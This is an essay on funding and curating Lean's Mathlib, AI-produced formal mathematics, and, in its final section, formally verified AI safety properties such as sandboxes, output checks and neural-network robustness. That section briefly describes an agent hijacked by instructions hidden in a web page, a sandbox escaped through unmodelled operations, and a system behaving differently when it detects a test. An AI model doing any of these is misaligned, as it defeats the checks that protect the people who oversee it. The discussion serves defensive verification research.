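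A donor can also influence the work without giving orders. The AI for Math Fund supports the use of AI in mathematics, so applicants have a reason to propose projects that involve AI. Someone who wants to reorganise Mathlib's linear algebra by hand has fewer places to apply. Over time this could change what the community works on, even if every grant is worthwhile.

The donors' intermediaries also have close ties. Tom Kalil is chief executive of Renaissance Philanthropy, which hosts the Mathlib Initiative, and the 2024 tax filing lists him as the unpaid chair of Convergent Research, which hosts the Lean FRO. This may help the two organisations coordinate, but it also gives one person a senior role in both.

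There are good replies to these worries. Mathlib's maintainers still decide what goes into the library, and no public evidence suggests that Gerko or Kalil has tried to influence them. The Initiative keeps a public list where anyone can suggest work, and its staff have promised to consider each suggestion. If the money stopped, the open licence would let people keep using and improving the library without the donor's permission. But they would lose the paid reviewers, and by then contributors might rely on faster reviews.

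In 2025, the realistic alternative to Gerko's gift was a library with a long review queue and very little money of its own, not a balanced group of donors. Accepting the gift was therefore sensible, but relying on a second one from him would be riskier.

### AI labs as users, funders and a source of work

AI labs train and test provers on Mathlib, so they are among the few users that may gain enough from it to pay a large share of the cost. They also produce much of the new mathematics that others have to check. Some mathematicians were already uneasy about the industry's influence. *Mathematicians warn of AI threats to profession as industry encroaches* reports that the Leiden Declaration, which 16 researchers published on 2 June 2026, includes a warning about that influence.

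The Simons Foundation (2026) announced its $15 million programme on 15 October, nine days after OpenAI released its 722 mathematics papers. OpenAI pledged $5 million, which Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) presented as a response to criticism. The article quoted the Association for Human Mathematics: "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done."

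Reports differ on the other contributions. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026), the announcements did not give separate amounts for Anthropic and the Simons Foundation. *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷”* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, puts Anthropic's share at $5 million, made up of money, computing and access to Claude. If so, the Simons Foundation's share would also be $5 million.

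The programme will pay for workshops, conferences and other activities to help mathematicians assess AI results and develop standards for reviewing them. EconoTimes does not list maintaining Lean or Mathlib among the uses of the money. Both would benefit indirectly if mathematicians got better at checking AI-written code, but the programme could also encourage people to submit more of it to Mathlib.

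OpenAI's pledge is also modest compared with the amount of reading the company has created. If all $5 million went towards the 722 papers, each would get about $6,900. That would pay a mathematician who costs $200,000 a year, over 230 working days, for about eight days. This may be enough time to read a short paper, but probably not a long proof in an unfamiliar field. The programme is also meant to cover other AI results.

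Critics worry that such gifts let a lab buy goodwill and gain influence over the people who judge its work. The Simons Foundation will choose recipients through a proposal process, which gives some protection against this. But OpenAI and Anthropic will also supply AI tools and computing to researchers with foundation support, and a mathematician who depends on a lab's tools may be slower to criticise that lab.

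However, refusing the labs' money would not make them publish less, and it would leave mathematicians with the same amount to read and fewer resources. The labs have also helped in ways that these sums don't include, as when OpenAI's models found bugs in Lean's kernel. It seems fair that companies that profit from a shared library should help pay for it.

A fixed gift deals with only part of the problem, because a lab pays the same amount whether it releases 100 papers or 1,000. To tie the cost to output, a lab could set aside money for outside review each time it publishes a result, and more for longer proofs. The library could also limit how much it accepts, as some software projects already do with pull requests.

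Rust's common fund is probably the best available model for funding upkeep. OpenAI already contributes to it without choosing which maintainers to pay. If several labs paid into a similar fund for Mathlib, its maintainers could spend the money on the work they considered most urgent, including work no lab would have thought to sponsor.

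## Curated libraries and mass-produced formal code

Much of what a maintainers' fund would pay for is curation, which means choosing what belongs in a library, deciding what form each definition and theorem should take, and continually revising the result so that the parts fit together. Mathlib's maintainers and reviewers do this largely by hand. In 2026, autoformalization, the use of AI to translate written mathematics into checked formal code, began to produce code much faster than they could curate it.

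### A library, a verification and a registry

A reusable library is meant to supply definitions and theorems for proofs that nobody has planned yet, so its contributors care about general statements, good names and sensible organisation. A one-off verification is meant to establish that a particular theorem is true. Its code has served its purpose once checkers have accepted the proof and somebody has confirmed that the statement is the right one. A registry is a public record of verified theorems, and the code stays in its authors' own repositories.

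The beginner's guide by Liehr and colleagues is for mathematicians who want to verify their own results, not write curated code for Mathlib. According to the guide, its prompts can formalize any paper under 150 pages that is self-contained apart from material already in Mathlib. So even a one-off verification usually depends on a library that other people curate.

### Why a correct proof can be hard to build on

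This theorem uses the function "twice" from earlier:

```lean
theorem twice_twice_add (a b : ℕ) :
    twice (twice (a + b)) = twice (twice a) + twice (twice b) := by
  have h (x y : ℕ) : twice (x + y) = twice x + twice y := by
    unfold twice
    exact add_add_add_comm x y x y
  rw [h, h]
```

The line that starts with "have" proves a useful fact about "twice", but other theorems can't cite it because it exists only inside this proof. The next person who needs it has to prove it again. A library author would have made it a separate lemma.

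Special cases cause a similar problem. A theorem proved only for the prime 5 doesn't help someone working with 7, even though it is as certain as a theorem proved for all primes. In *Formalize everything, now!* (2026), Justin Asher, who builds tools for Lean, reports that Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem covers its prerequisites only in the cases it needs. Anthropic described its code as much longer than necessary and unsuitable for Mathlib.

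Some one-off projects turn out to be useful. In one of Ilin's examples from Lean Pool, the proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture uses an entropy library that was already in the archive. This was possible because both projects worked with the same version of Mathlib.

### The scale reached in 2026

An internal version of Anthropic's Claude wrote the Fermat proof in eleven days in August 2026. People wrote only the one-line statement. The proof has 13 million lines, so the model produced as much code as all of Mathlib about every two days. Andrew Wiles's original proof has 129 pages (Udinmwen, 2026, *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*), so the formal version has about 100,000 lines of Lean for each original page.

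In November the company Axiom released an even larger project, described in *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*. Its 16 million lines cover a 7,500-page online reference work on algebraic geometry. That is only about 2,100 lines per page, probably because the reference work develops its subject from the foundations, while Wiles could cite decades of other people's results. The AI-written library Tau Ceti had reached 6.5 million lines by then, according to *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026).

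| Project | Lines of Lean | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 2.5 million | Curated general library |
| Lean Pool | 3.2 million | Archive of separate projects |
| Tau Ceti | 6.5 million | AI-written general library |
| Anthropic's Fermat proof | 13 million | One-off verification |
| Axiom's Stacks Project | 16 million | AI-era library for algebraic geometry |

Projects of this size take a lot of time and memory to check. According to Asher, building the Fermat proof takes about five and a half hours on a machine with 96 cores and more than 150 gigabytes of memory. Checking it with comparator takes another 15 hours on a single core and up to 300 gigabytes of memory. Buzzard found that the proof has only about five times as many lines as Mathlib but takes nearly 20 times as long to compile, so each line takes nearly four times as long on average.

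The mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman estimates that formalising all known mathematics would take about 10 billion lines. If build time grew in proportion, one such machine would need almost six months to build them, so six machines could build them once a month. A large organisation could afford that. Repairs would be a bigger problem. Upgrading Lean Pool to Lean 4.34.0 changed about one line in 500. At that rate, upgrading 10 billion lines would change about 20 million, eight times as many as Mathlib contains.

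Large libraries also need a lot of storage for compiled files. Tau Ceti's organisers keep these files for many revisions of the library, and every new version of Lean requires another full build and another set of files.

Without a shared library, projects may also duplicate background work. In May 2026 OpenAI disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture in geometry. The argument is short but relies on class field theory, an area of number theory that Mathlib did not contain. Asher reports that a formal proof that assumed two results from that theory had about 33,000 lines, while the complete version had 1.2 million. Ten projects of this kind would total about 12 million lines if each wrote the background itself, but could total 1.5 million if they used a shared library.

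### How Tau Ceti works

Tau Ceti is an attempt to build that kind of library with AI authors. The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative are helping to set it up. Its rules divide the work as follows.

1. People write a roadmap, a plan for formalizing an area of mathematics, mostly in ordinary prose. Other people review each change to it. The first roadmaps include partial differential equations and reductive algebraic groups.
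2. An AI agent looks for work. The standard software puts maintenance and review ahead of new material, and tells the agent to avoid topics that somebody else has claimed.
3. The agent writes the code and opens a pull request, which may add at most 3,000 lines. It may not depend on another unmerged request.
4. Automatic checks run Mathlib's linters and look for missing documentation.
5. AI reviewers judge the request against public rubrics that people have written. These cover correctness, generality, reuse, naming and proof quality, among other things. They tell the reviewers to search for mistranslated statements and for statements that are true for trivial reasons.
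6. The reviewers approve the request, ask for changes or block it. The author can revise it and request another review.
7. After approval, software tests the change with the rest of the library, audits the axioms and merges it.

People can report problems with the code, but AI makes the corrections. Contributors pay for the AI that writes their code, and the organisers want the largest contributors to eventually pay for reviews too.

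If the same model writes and reviews a definition, it may overlook the same mistake both times, much as two checkers that share code can fail together. Contributors can run reviews with Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, which should help if the reviewing model differs from the one that wrote the definition. The organisers are also developing ways to compare the quality of reviews.

Software checks every hour for a newer version of Mathlib that Tau Ceti could move to, and agents repair whatever breaks. Tau Ceti follows Mathlib's design decisions but does not submit code to it. Mathlib's contributors may adapt Tau Ceti's material for their own pull requests, but nobody appears to have published how much they have taken.

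### Formal Frontier and Palomar

Formal Frontier uses AI agents to turn textbooks and research papers into separate Lean libraries. It had published 41 by October, according to *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right*, Alonso's (2026) review of the post by Avigad and his co-authors. A month later, Asher and Pellegrino counted 44 libraries totaling 713,000 lines. Many depend on others in the collection. Ten did not build completely, although only 32 of the collection's 3,273 files were missing.

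Palomar is a registry. The Lean FRO and the new institute for computer-aided reasoning at Carnegie Mellon started it, and Tao, one of its scientific advisers, announced in August that it was open for submissions. An author submits a fixed version of a repository with three parts:

- A short "challenge file" states the results in Lean.
- A "solution module" contains the proofs, which can be of any length.
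- A description explains the results in ordinary language and includes disclosures about the project.

Comparator checks that the solution proves exactly what is in the challenge file. A language model then judges whether the description matches the formal statements, and its judgment can vary between runs. Tao stresses that Palomar is not a peer-reviewed journal. It helps readers mainly by showing them which short file to examine. Authors who update their code must resubmit it, so an entry is evidence that a particular version was correct, not that the code works with the current version of Lean.

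Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a catalogue of AI-formalized research papers, comes with a similar warning. Lean's kernel has checked the proofs, but people still have to verify that the statements match the papers.

### How good Tau Ceti's code is

Projects usually report only that their code compiles without gaps, as *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) points out, so evidence about quality is scarce. In the best comparison so far, Asher and Pellegrino measured simple features of Mathlib, two smaller libraries that people review, and four AI-generated ones.

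| Feature | Mathlib | Mathlib's one-off proofs | PhysLib (human-reviewed) | Tau Ceti | Formal Frontier | Atlas (Meta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts proved inside a proof, per theorem | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 3.22 |
| Declarations that other files cannot use | 1.1% | 3.3% | 3.4% | 14.0% | 17.2% | 37.1% |
| Declarations that are type-class instances | 10.7% | 6.4% | 5.4% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 1.2% |
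| Theorems with three or more explicit arguments | 23% | 19% | 31% | 44% | 54% | 47% |

The first row counts facts like h in the example above. Tau Ceti has four times as many per theorem as Mathlib, but the same number as the one-off proofs that Mathlib's community keeps outside the main library. So the difference from Mathlib may come from writing with a particular target in mind rather than from AI authorship.

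The other rows are harder to explain that way because the one-off proofs are much closer to Mathlib on all of them. With fewer instances, fewer general theorems apply automatically, so users have to do more work and supply explicit arguments by hand.

Tau Ceti does better than Mathlib on some of the less prominent measurements. Its typical definition has five theorems about it, compared with two in Mathlib, which gives more chances to expose a wrong definition. Other files use 42% of its declarations, compared with 29% in Mathlib, which shows that parts of the library build on each other.

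Asher and Pellegrino calculated several dozen statistics and reported only those that best illustrated the differences. They have not tested whether cleaning up code improves these statistics, and Mathlib has had years of cleaning. They also left out the Fermat proof and Axiom's Stacks Project because these took too many resources to build and analyse, so their results cannot be used to confirm Axiom's description of its library as reusable. The unflattering results for AI code are more credible because Asher campaigns for mass formalization.

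Other research suggests a reason for the mixed results. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026) argues that AI now writes acceptable proofs but is noticeably weaker at writing libraries, because a library's quality depends on global judgments. An agent can extract a lemma from a long proof by looking at that proof alone, and Lean will confirm that nothing broke, but to choose the right level of generality, the agent has to anticipate what other people will need. *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (Ilin and Nugent, 2026) similarly distinguishes complaints that an automatic loop can fix from those that require judgment about future reuse.

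AI reviewers have to make such judgments too. *ProofJudge* (2026) describes an AI judge that follows a rubric based on Mathlib's review standards and gives each proof five scores from 1 to 10, including one for the quality of the statement. The judge can search Mathlib as a human reviewer would, which should help it notice duplicates, but searching doesn't show what later users will need.

### The sphere-packing clean-up

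The sphere-packing problem is to find how densely equal balls can fill space. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska solved it in eight dimensions, where the best arrangement fills π⁴/384, or about 25%, of the space. In March 2024 she and Sidharth Hariharan began to formalize the proof in Lean. Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026) write in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* that they wanted a proof that others could read, maintain and reuse.

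By early 2026 people had written about 20,000 lines of formal code, including the definitions, the statement of the main theorem and much of the background on modular forms, the special functions behind Viazovska's argument. They had also published a detailed plan of the remaining steps. Loeffler (2026), in *Formalizing modular forms*, recalls that in autumn 2025 the team invited AI companies to contribute. One of them, Math, Inc., sent a few small pull requests and then stopped communicating.

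In February, Math, Inc.'s system Gauss finished the eight-dimensional proof in five days, bringing the project to about 80,000 lines, which an automatic clean-up reduced to 60,000. Other accounts differ: Loeffler's slides give a reduction from 200,000 lines to 50,000, while Math, Inc. (2026) reports one from a peak of 500,000 to about 200,000. The company's figures probably include its separate proof for 24 dimensions, which Scientific American puts at around 120,000 lines. Adding the 80,000 lines for eight dimensions gives about 200,000.

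Hariharan and colleagues found it easier to generate code with Gauss than to clean it up. Gauss repeated arguments and introduced many small definitions with few or no lemmas about them. Some of its proofs were hundreds of lines long, but it also wrote separate proofs of trivial facts such as 4 = 2 + 2 and proved special cases of theorems already in Mathlib.

Viazovska's proof involves integrals along paths in the complex plane, and a standard theorem allows one path to be exchanged for another without changing the integral. Mathlib had this theorem for rectangular paths. Gauss proved it for the particular shapes the argument needed, which was enough to finish. The team wanted to extend the result to a broader class of paths, as library code would have required, so that later projects could use it too.

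At the time of their spring paper, Hariharan and colleagues were still bringing the code up to Mathlib's standards. By October, according to Avigad and colleagues, the team had found it better to throw the code away and do the work properly, still with plenty of help from AI. In an August talk, *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation*, Hariharan (2026) called this part of the project "canonising a verification". No published account appears to give the hours spent on either approach, so it is hard to say how much time the AI-written proof saved or added.

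Hariharan told Scientific American that, before the takeover, part of the formalization was meant to become a student's undergraduate thesis. Auguste Poiroux, who works at Math, Inc. and co-wrote the spring paper, admitted that the company had not fully considered the consequences. Tau Ceti's organisers have since promised to delete material from their roadmaps, or even from the library, if it gets in the way of a student project.

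### Should people formalize everything now?

Asher supports Lichtman's proposal for a Mathematics Autoformalization Project, which Lichtman compares to the Human Genome Project. Universities, AI labs, donors and governments would build a single open library of all known mathematics, independent of any company. The library would contain one definition of each concept and one proof of each result, with every formal statement linked to its informal source.

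Asher first claims that autoformalization now works at scale, and the Fermat proof is good evidence for that. Asher also claims that every group currently has to formalize the same background. The unit distance proof supports this, but how much work a shared library saves depends on how the background is written. If class field theory is formalized only in the special cases one proof needs, the next group may have to start again. The argument is therefore strong support for a well-designed library, but much weaker support for producing code as fast as possible.

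Asher's further claim that machines can build only on mathematics that somebody has formalized is too strong. He himself notes that AI systems found most of their recent results informally and formalized them afterwards. They evidently don't need the formal background to discover a result, though they do need it to have the result checked.

Avigad and colleagues support formalizing all of mathematics too, and according to Alonso they think most of it could be done within three years, but they object to doing it as quickly as possible. Their first premise is that when nobody doubts a theorem, the value of a formal proof lies in what people can do with it afterwards. This applies to Fermat and sphere packing but not to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, where most of the written proof was incomprehensible and the Lean version played a key role in convincing people. Even an ugly one-off verification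 is valuable for new results like this.

They also argue that AI-written code has been hard to build on. The sphere-packing project is good evidence, since people seriously tried to reuse the code and gave up. However, Math, Inc. had set Gauss the goal of finishing a proof, so Tau Ceti is a fairer test of whether AI can build a library. The results there are mixed.

Their most serious concern is that a bad effort would discourage good research, disrupt the norms that research depends on and set the field back decades. They give little direct evidence for damage on that scale. Bad code in its own repository is easy to ignore, and the sphere-packing team discarded theirs within months. Bad code would do more harm in an official library that other projects had to use, such as Lichtman's single canonical library, because replacing its definitions would break everything built on them.

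The effect on people is harder to reverse. In 2024 Buzzard had just received about £934,000 to work on Fermat's Last Theorem for five years. He is continuing the work after Anthropic's announcement, but anyone applying for a similar grant now would have to explain why a theorem with a formal proof needs a better one. If funders aren't convinced, the better proof may never be written.

Cheap AI weakens both sides' case for urgency. If agents can soon replace a bad library in a few weeks, a bad library will do less lasting damage, but there is also less to gain from rushing to build a library today. If the cost of formalization halved every year, waiting a year would save half the money, but research groups would keep formalizing the same background material in the meantime. It therefore makes sense to start with the background that many projects already need and leave rarely used results until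 later.

In practice, the two sides disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. Avigad and colleagues want donors to support Mathlib, Tau Ceti and Formal Frontier, and propose a nonprofit platform on which mathematicians control the tools. Three of them, Commelin, Nash and Topaz, lead the Mathlib Initiative and so have a stake in this. Avigad and colleagues disagree with Asher mainly about the order of work. They want standards and human plans to come first, and they think accepting bad code with the intention of fixing it later is counterproductive.

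### How much people would still have to read

*Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* (2026) proposes a compromise between Mathlib's human review and Tau Ceti's AI review. In a library for one field of applied mathematics, people would check that each formal statement matches the informal one, but would not read the proofs.

At Tau Ceti's present size, this might be manageable. Reading all of the library's 366,101 declarations at one minute each would take about 6,100 hours, or just under four work-years. Most would take longer, but readers could skip minor lemmas and concentrate on definitions and main theorems. A library of 10 billion lines with the same density of declarations would need nearly 6,000 work-years, so people could check only a small part of it. The compromise also leaves out much of what Mathlib's reviewers do, such as asking for proofs that are easy to maintain.

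Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard on 22 and 23 October 2026 to discuss research in the age of AI. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that formal proof supplement existing mathematical practice and that subject experts guide the building and maintenance of reusable libraries. It also calls for connected, curated repositories of mathematics. Its position is closer to that of Avigad and colleagues than to Asher's because it puts experts in charge of the libraries.

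Experts will need time for this work, and they currently get little credit for it. The summit participants therefore recommend that universities count formalization and the maintenance of shared projects in hiring and promotion, and that they reward mathematicians who turn a verified AI proof into something others can read. Departments can ignore this advice, and a young mathematician deciding whether to spend a year improving a library will probably look at whom they actually hire.

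## What a library of verified AI safety properties would contain

The libraries described so far contain mostly mathematics. Some researchers want a similar library for AI safety, where a developer could reuse a proved property of a sandbox or a neural network much as a mathematician cites a lemma.

A verified safety property has three parts:

- a model, which is a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings
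- a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must do or must never do
- a checked argument that every behaviour the model allows meets the specification

The library might contain a verified property of a sandbox that should stop an AI agent from changing files outside one folder. The formal model of the sandbox lists the operations the agent can request and what each does to the files. The specification is that no sequence of these operations changes a file outside the folder. The argument is a proof that a proof assistant's kernel can check. If the real operating system offers an operation that the formal model leaves out, the agent may still be able to change files outside the folder, even though the proof is correct.

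A kernel can check only the proof, so people have to judge whether the specification expresses the intended property, as they do with the statement of a theorem. They also have to judge whether the model matches a real machine and the people around it, a problem that pure mathematics doesn't have.

The candidates for such a library range from fairly easy to formalize to perhaps impossible.

| Kind of property | Example of a specification | What is hardest to get right |
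|---|---|---|
| Software around an AI system | An agent can't open a file without permission | The layers below the proof, such as the operating system |
| Bounded property of one neural network | Tiny changes to this image never change its label | Scaling to large networks, and choosing a property that matters |
| Statistical guarantee | The system fails in at most one case in 1,000 | Whether future cases resemble the ones tested or modelled |
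| "Does no harm" in an open world | None that people agree on | Both the model and the definition of harm |

### Software around an AI system

The best worked-out examples of the first kind come from ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. One example is an output path that sends everything an AI system produces, including text and tool calls, through a chain of checks c₁ to cₙ. The property to prove is

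if x leaves the system, then x has passed c₁, c₂, …, cₙ

This property guarantees that no output can bypass the checks, but not that the checks recognise dangerous content. It would still hold, without protecting anyone, if every check approved every output.

Another example is a runtime that gives each agent unforgeable tokens for the tools, files and network connections it may use. The designers assume that an attacker may have taken over the agent, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page. They aim to prove that even then it can use only the tokens it holds. Even with this proof, an agent with permission to send email could still send a harmful message.

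These properties are relatively easy to formalize because their proofs can treat the AI model as a black box that might output anything. The proofs therefore remain valid when a developer replaces the model with a newer one.

CSLib aims to provide the common definitions that such proofs need. In *CSLib*, Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) describe it as a Lean library that should do for computer science what Mathlib does for mathematics. They come from Amazon, Google DeepMind, the Lean FRO and several universities. One of CSLib's basic definitions is a labelled transition system, a set of states with labelled steps between them. The sandbox could be modelled as one, with a state for each possible arrangement of the files and a step for each operation. Its specification would then be that no sequence of steps leads to a forbidden state.

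Barrett and colleagues also plan an intermediate language called Boole. Software would translate ordinary Rust or C++ code into Boole and generate the theorems to be proved about that code. Much of this was still a plan in February 2026, when they called the amount of computer science in Lean "quite limited". *Computer Science as Infrastructure* (2026), from the same month, presents the first shared components, including definitions of how programs run.

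An example in the CSLib paper shows that fidelity matters here too. The paper gives a theorem that merge sort, a standard sorting method, needs at most about n × log₂ n comparisons for a list of n items. But the count includes only comparisons the programmer has marked, so if the programmer forgets to mark one, Lean will accept a bound that is too low.

The Lean FRO is working on related tools, including a better generator for the theorems needed to verify a program. In its Hex project, people write specifications for algebra software, and AI agents write the code and the proofs. A verified sandbox or permission system could use CSLib and these tools, although none of them are specific to AI.

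### Local robustness as a formula

The standard example of a property of a neural network is local robustness. Suppose a network gives an image x a score for each possible label, and f_c(x) is its score for label c. The network is locally robust at x if

for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i, f_c(x′) > f_j(x′) for every label j ≠ c

In words, if each colour value in the image changes by at most ε, label c still gets the highest score. An image from CIFAR-10, a common test set, has 3,072 such values. With ε at 1/255, each value can stay the same or move one step up or down on the usual 0 to 255 scale. Counting only whole steps, that allows 3³⁰⁷² images, far too many to test.

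A verifier instead computes bounds that hold for all of them. Many networks consist mostly of weighted sums and a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. Suppose a tiny network has one input x between −1 and 1, and the correct label wins by the margin

m(x) = 0.5 + ReLU(x) − x

Bounding each term separately gives ReLU(x) ≥ 0 and −x ≥ −1, so m(x) ≥ −0.5. This bound leaves open a negative margin, which would mean that the wrong label wins, so the verifier can split the problem at 0. If x is negative, ReLU(x) is 0 and −x is positive, so the margin is above 0.5. If x is 0 or more, ReLU(x) equals x, the two terms cancel, and the margin is exactly 0.5. The margin is at least 0.5 in both cases, so the correct label always wins.

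The best tools combine bounding and splitting in this way. In the worst case, each ReLU that the bounds leave undecided doubles the number of cases. Each network in a well-known benchmark based on aircraft collision avoidance has 300 ReLUs.

Local robustness is also a narrow property, because it concerns one image at a time and a slight rotation can change many pixel values by more than ε. If the developer retrains the network, f changes and somebody has to prove the property again. Library users could therefore reuse the definition of robustness, or a theorem that a bounding method is sound, more easily than a result about one network.

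### What neural-network verifiers can handle

Developers of these verifiers compare them in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that eight teams took part that year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports results for 13 tools.

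The competition depends on two shared formats, ONNX for networks and VNN-LIB for specifications. The first version of VNN-LIB had no well-defined syntax, so tools accepted slightly different variants. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and can express properties that compare several networks. Every set of problems in the main track was available in the new version.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code.

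| Problem set | Parameters per network | Inputs that vary | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Image classification (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Generating camera images | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |

The number of parameters can be a misleading guide to how hard a network is to verify. The networks that generate images are large, but only five of their inputs vary. The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. In the main test of vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, the networks had two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. A language model with 10 billion parameters would be more than 130,000 times as large as any of those transformers.

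One set of problems tests small language classifiers, including one that should recognise when a user is asking a chatbot whether it is human. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The researchers reword the sentence in various ways and draw the smallest box that contains all the resulting points. The verifier then tries to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the same label. A successful proof guarantees this for the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, but doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers. A new rewording may also fall outside the box.

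Most of these results also lack a checked proof. A tool that reports that a property fails has to supply an input that violates the property, and the organisers run the network on that input. When a tool reports that the property holds, the organisers have no proof to check, so they can catch a false claim only if another tool finds a counterexample or they already know the answer.

Verification tools make mistakes in the competition, even though a wrong answer loses 150 points and a right one earns only ten. The organisers recorded one incorrect result or missing counterexample for the winner, 94 for the fourth-placed tool and 955 for the last, which had a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require a proof whenever a tool reports that a property holds. Without a proof, a formal library could record the result only as the unproven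 output of a particular version of a tool.

Rounding is a further problem. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but computers round, so even for a small network, the model being verified differs slightly from the system people use. A counterexample close to the boundary can be genuine in one and not in the other. In 2026 the organisers still gave full points for a counterexample whose output missed the boundary by a tiny amount, but they no longer treated it as proof that a tool with the opposite answer was wrong. They acknowledge that borderline cases can still turn out differently when other software runs the network.

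### Guarantees about probability

When a system is too large to verify exactly, people can try to bound how often it fails. Suppose a system passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were 0.1% or more, the chance of this would be at most

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

The tester can then be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. Lean could check this calculation, but not its main assumption, that future cases come from the same source as the tests. The assumption fails if an attacker chooses the inputs, or if the system behaves differently when it detects a test. The bound is also weak for a popular service. With a million requests a day, a rate just under 0.1% allows nearly 1,000 failures a day.

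Another approach starts from a probabilistic model instead of a sample. Suppose a controller manages the water level in a tank that overflows at 100 centimetres. The level fluctuates at random, but somebody has proved that, under this controller, the next level is on average no higher than the current one. If the level starts at 10 centimetres, the probability that it ever reaches 100 is at most 10/100, or 10%. The function "level divided by 100" is a certificate for this bound, and mathematicians call this type of function a supermartingale.

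Finding a certificate for a complicated system can be very hard, but checking one is much easier, so a neural network can do the search without anyone having to trust it. The guarantee still depends on how the system is modeled. If a pipe bursts and the model doesn't include pipes, the 10% bound no longer applies.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024), whose authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes extending this approach to highly capable AI. It calls for a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which correspond to the three parts above. The world model describes how the AI system's actions affect everything around it. The specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier produces a certificate that people can audit.

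The argument for proving safety properties is that tests show only how a system behaved in the cases somebody tried, and with a very capable system, one untried case could lead to disaster. A proof can cover every case in a mathematical model of the system. Until recently, proofs took too much expert labour, but AI can now do much of the work, and a small proof-checking program can confirm the result even if nobody trusts the AI that found it.

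In one version of the plan, a "gatekeeper" would let a powerful AI system act only through a controller that came with a valid certificate. If this worked, society could use the AI without first establishing that its goals were good.

David Dalrymple, the lead author, also set up the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA. Its first plan, from early 2024, was to demonstrate the gatekeeper idea in areas such as energy grids and to build a consensus that powerful AI should be used only in this way. The programme now has £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, and its direction has changed considerably.

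In November 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million award for developing specialised machine learning. Dalrymple explained in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, so the necessary abilities would probably arrive without the award. The money went to an open-source toolkit that AI agents can use for modelling and verification. Dalrymple has since become the programme's technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, his co-author on the 2024 paper, now directs it.

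In May 2026, Ammann set out a new plan in *Safeguarded AI*. She writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, and that the programme will focus on making society more resilient. The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity. The agency offered £20 million for teams to build verified security software in eight-week cycles, with a separate team attacking each result. It now lists eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. The programme ends in late 2027.

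ARIA has moved most of its applied work to the first row of the table above. It still funds research on probabilistic models and specifications, and some earlier projects on physical systems continue. One team, for example, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built models of how those chains operate.

Parts of the new plan are also out of date. In May, ARIA described building a verified proof checker for a logic as rich as Lean's as an open problem, but Breitner's con-leche has since provided one for Lean.

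### Objections and replies

Many critics doubt that anyone can build an adequate world model. Engineers can describe the flow of power through a grid quite well, but to prove that a chatbot will never help someone plan an attack, they would need a model of what people do with its answers. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs give strong guarantees about symbols, not about the physical world.

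Supporters reply that a model can allow a range of possibilities instead of making exact predictions. For example, it can allow any electricity demand between 20 and 40 gigawatts, and a proof for the whole range covers whatever happens within it. A wider range is more likely to include the truth but makes it harder to prove anything useful. Ammann also proposes monitors that compare events with the model, and backup controllers for physical systems. That suits a grid, where operators can fall back on a simpler, more cautious controller. It would help less with a chatbot, because nobody can take back a dangerous answer once a user has read it.

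The specification is a separate difficulty. Nobody has written a precise definition of harm that people accept, and a system that optimises for an imperfect one may find its gaps. The usual reply is that a specification can be more modest. Ammann suggests limiting the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. For a grid controller, this could mean

P(blackout with the controller) ≤ P(blackout without it) + 0.001

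This condition is precise, and engineers could debate the number. But a controller that never does anything also meets the condition, so usefulness needs its own specification. Someone also has to decide which outcomes to include and how much risk is acceptable. These are partly political questions, and ARIA is funding social scientists to study how the people affected could help answer them.

This problem remains even if AI makes proofs easy to produce. Ammann expects that people will then mostly have to trust the specifications and assumptions, so a library of safety properties would need most of its human reviewers to check those.

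A third objection is that a proof covers only the model, so a "guarantee" may give people false confidence. ARIA largely accepts this. It warns in its call for proposals that a specification may be incomplete, a list of threats may omit real attacks, and assumptions may fail in use. It therefore also wants to pay attackers to test the verified software.

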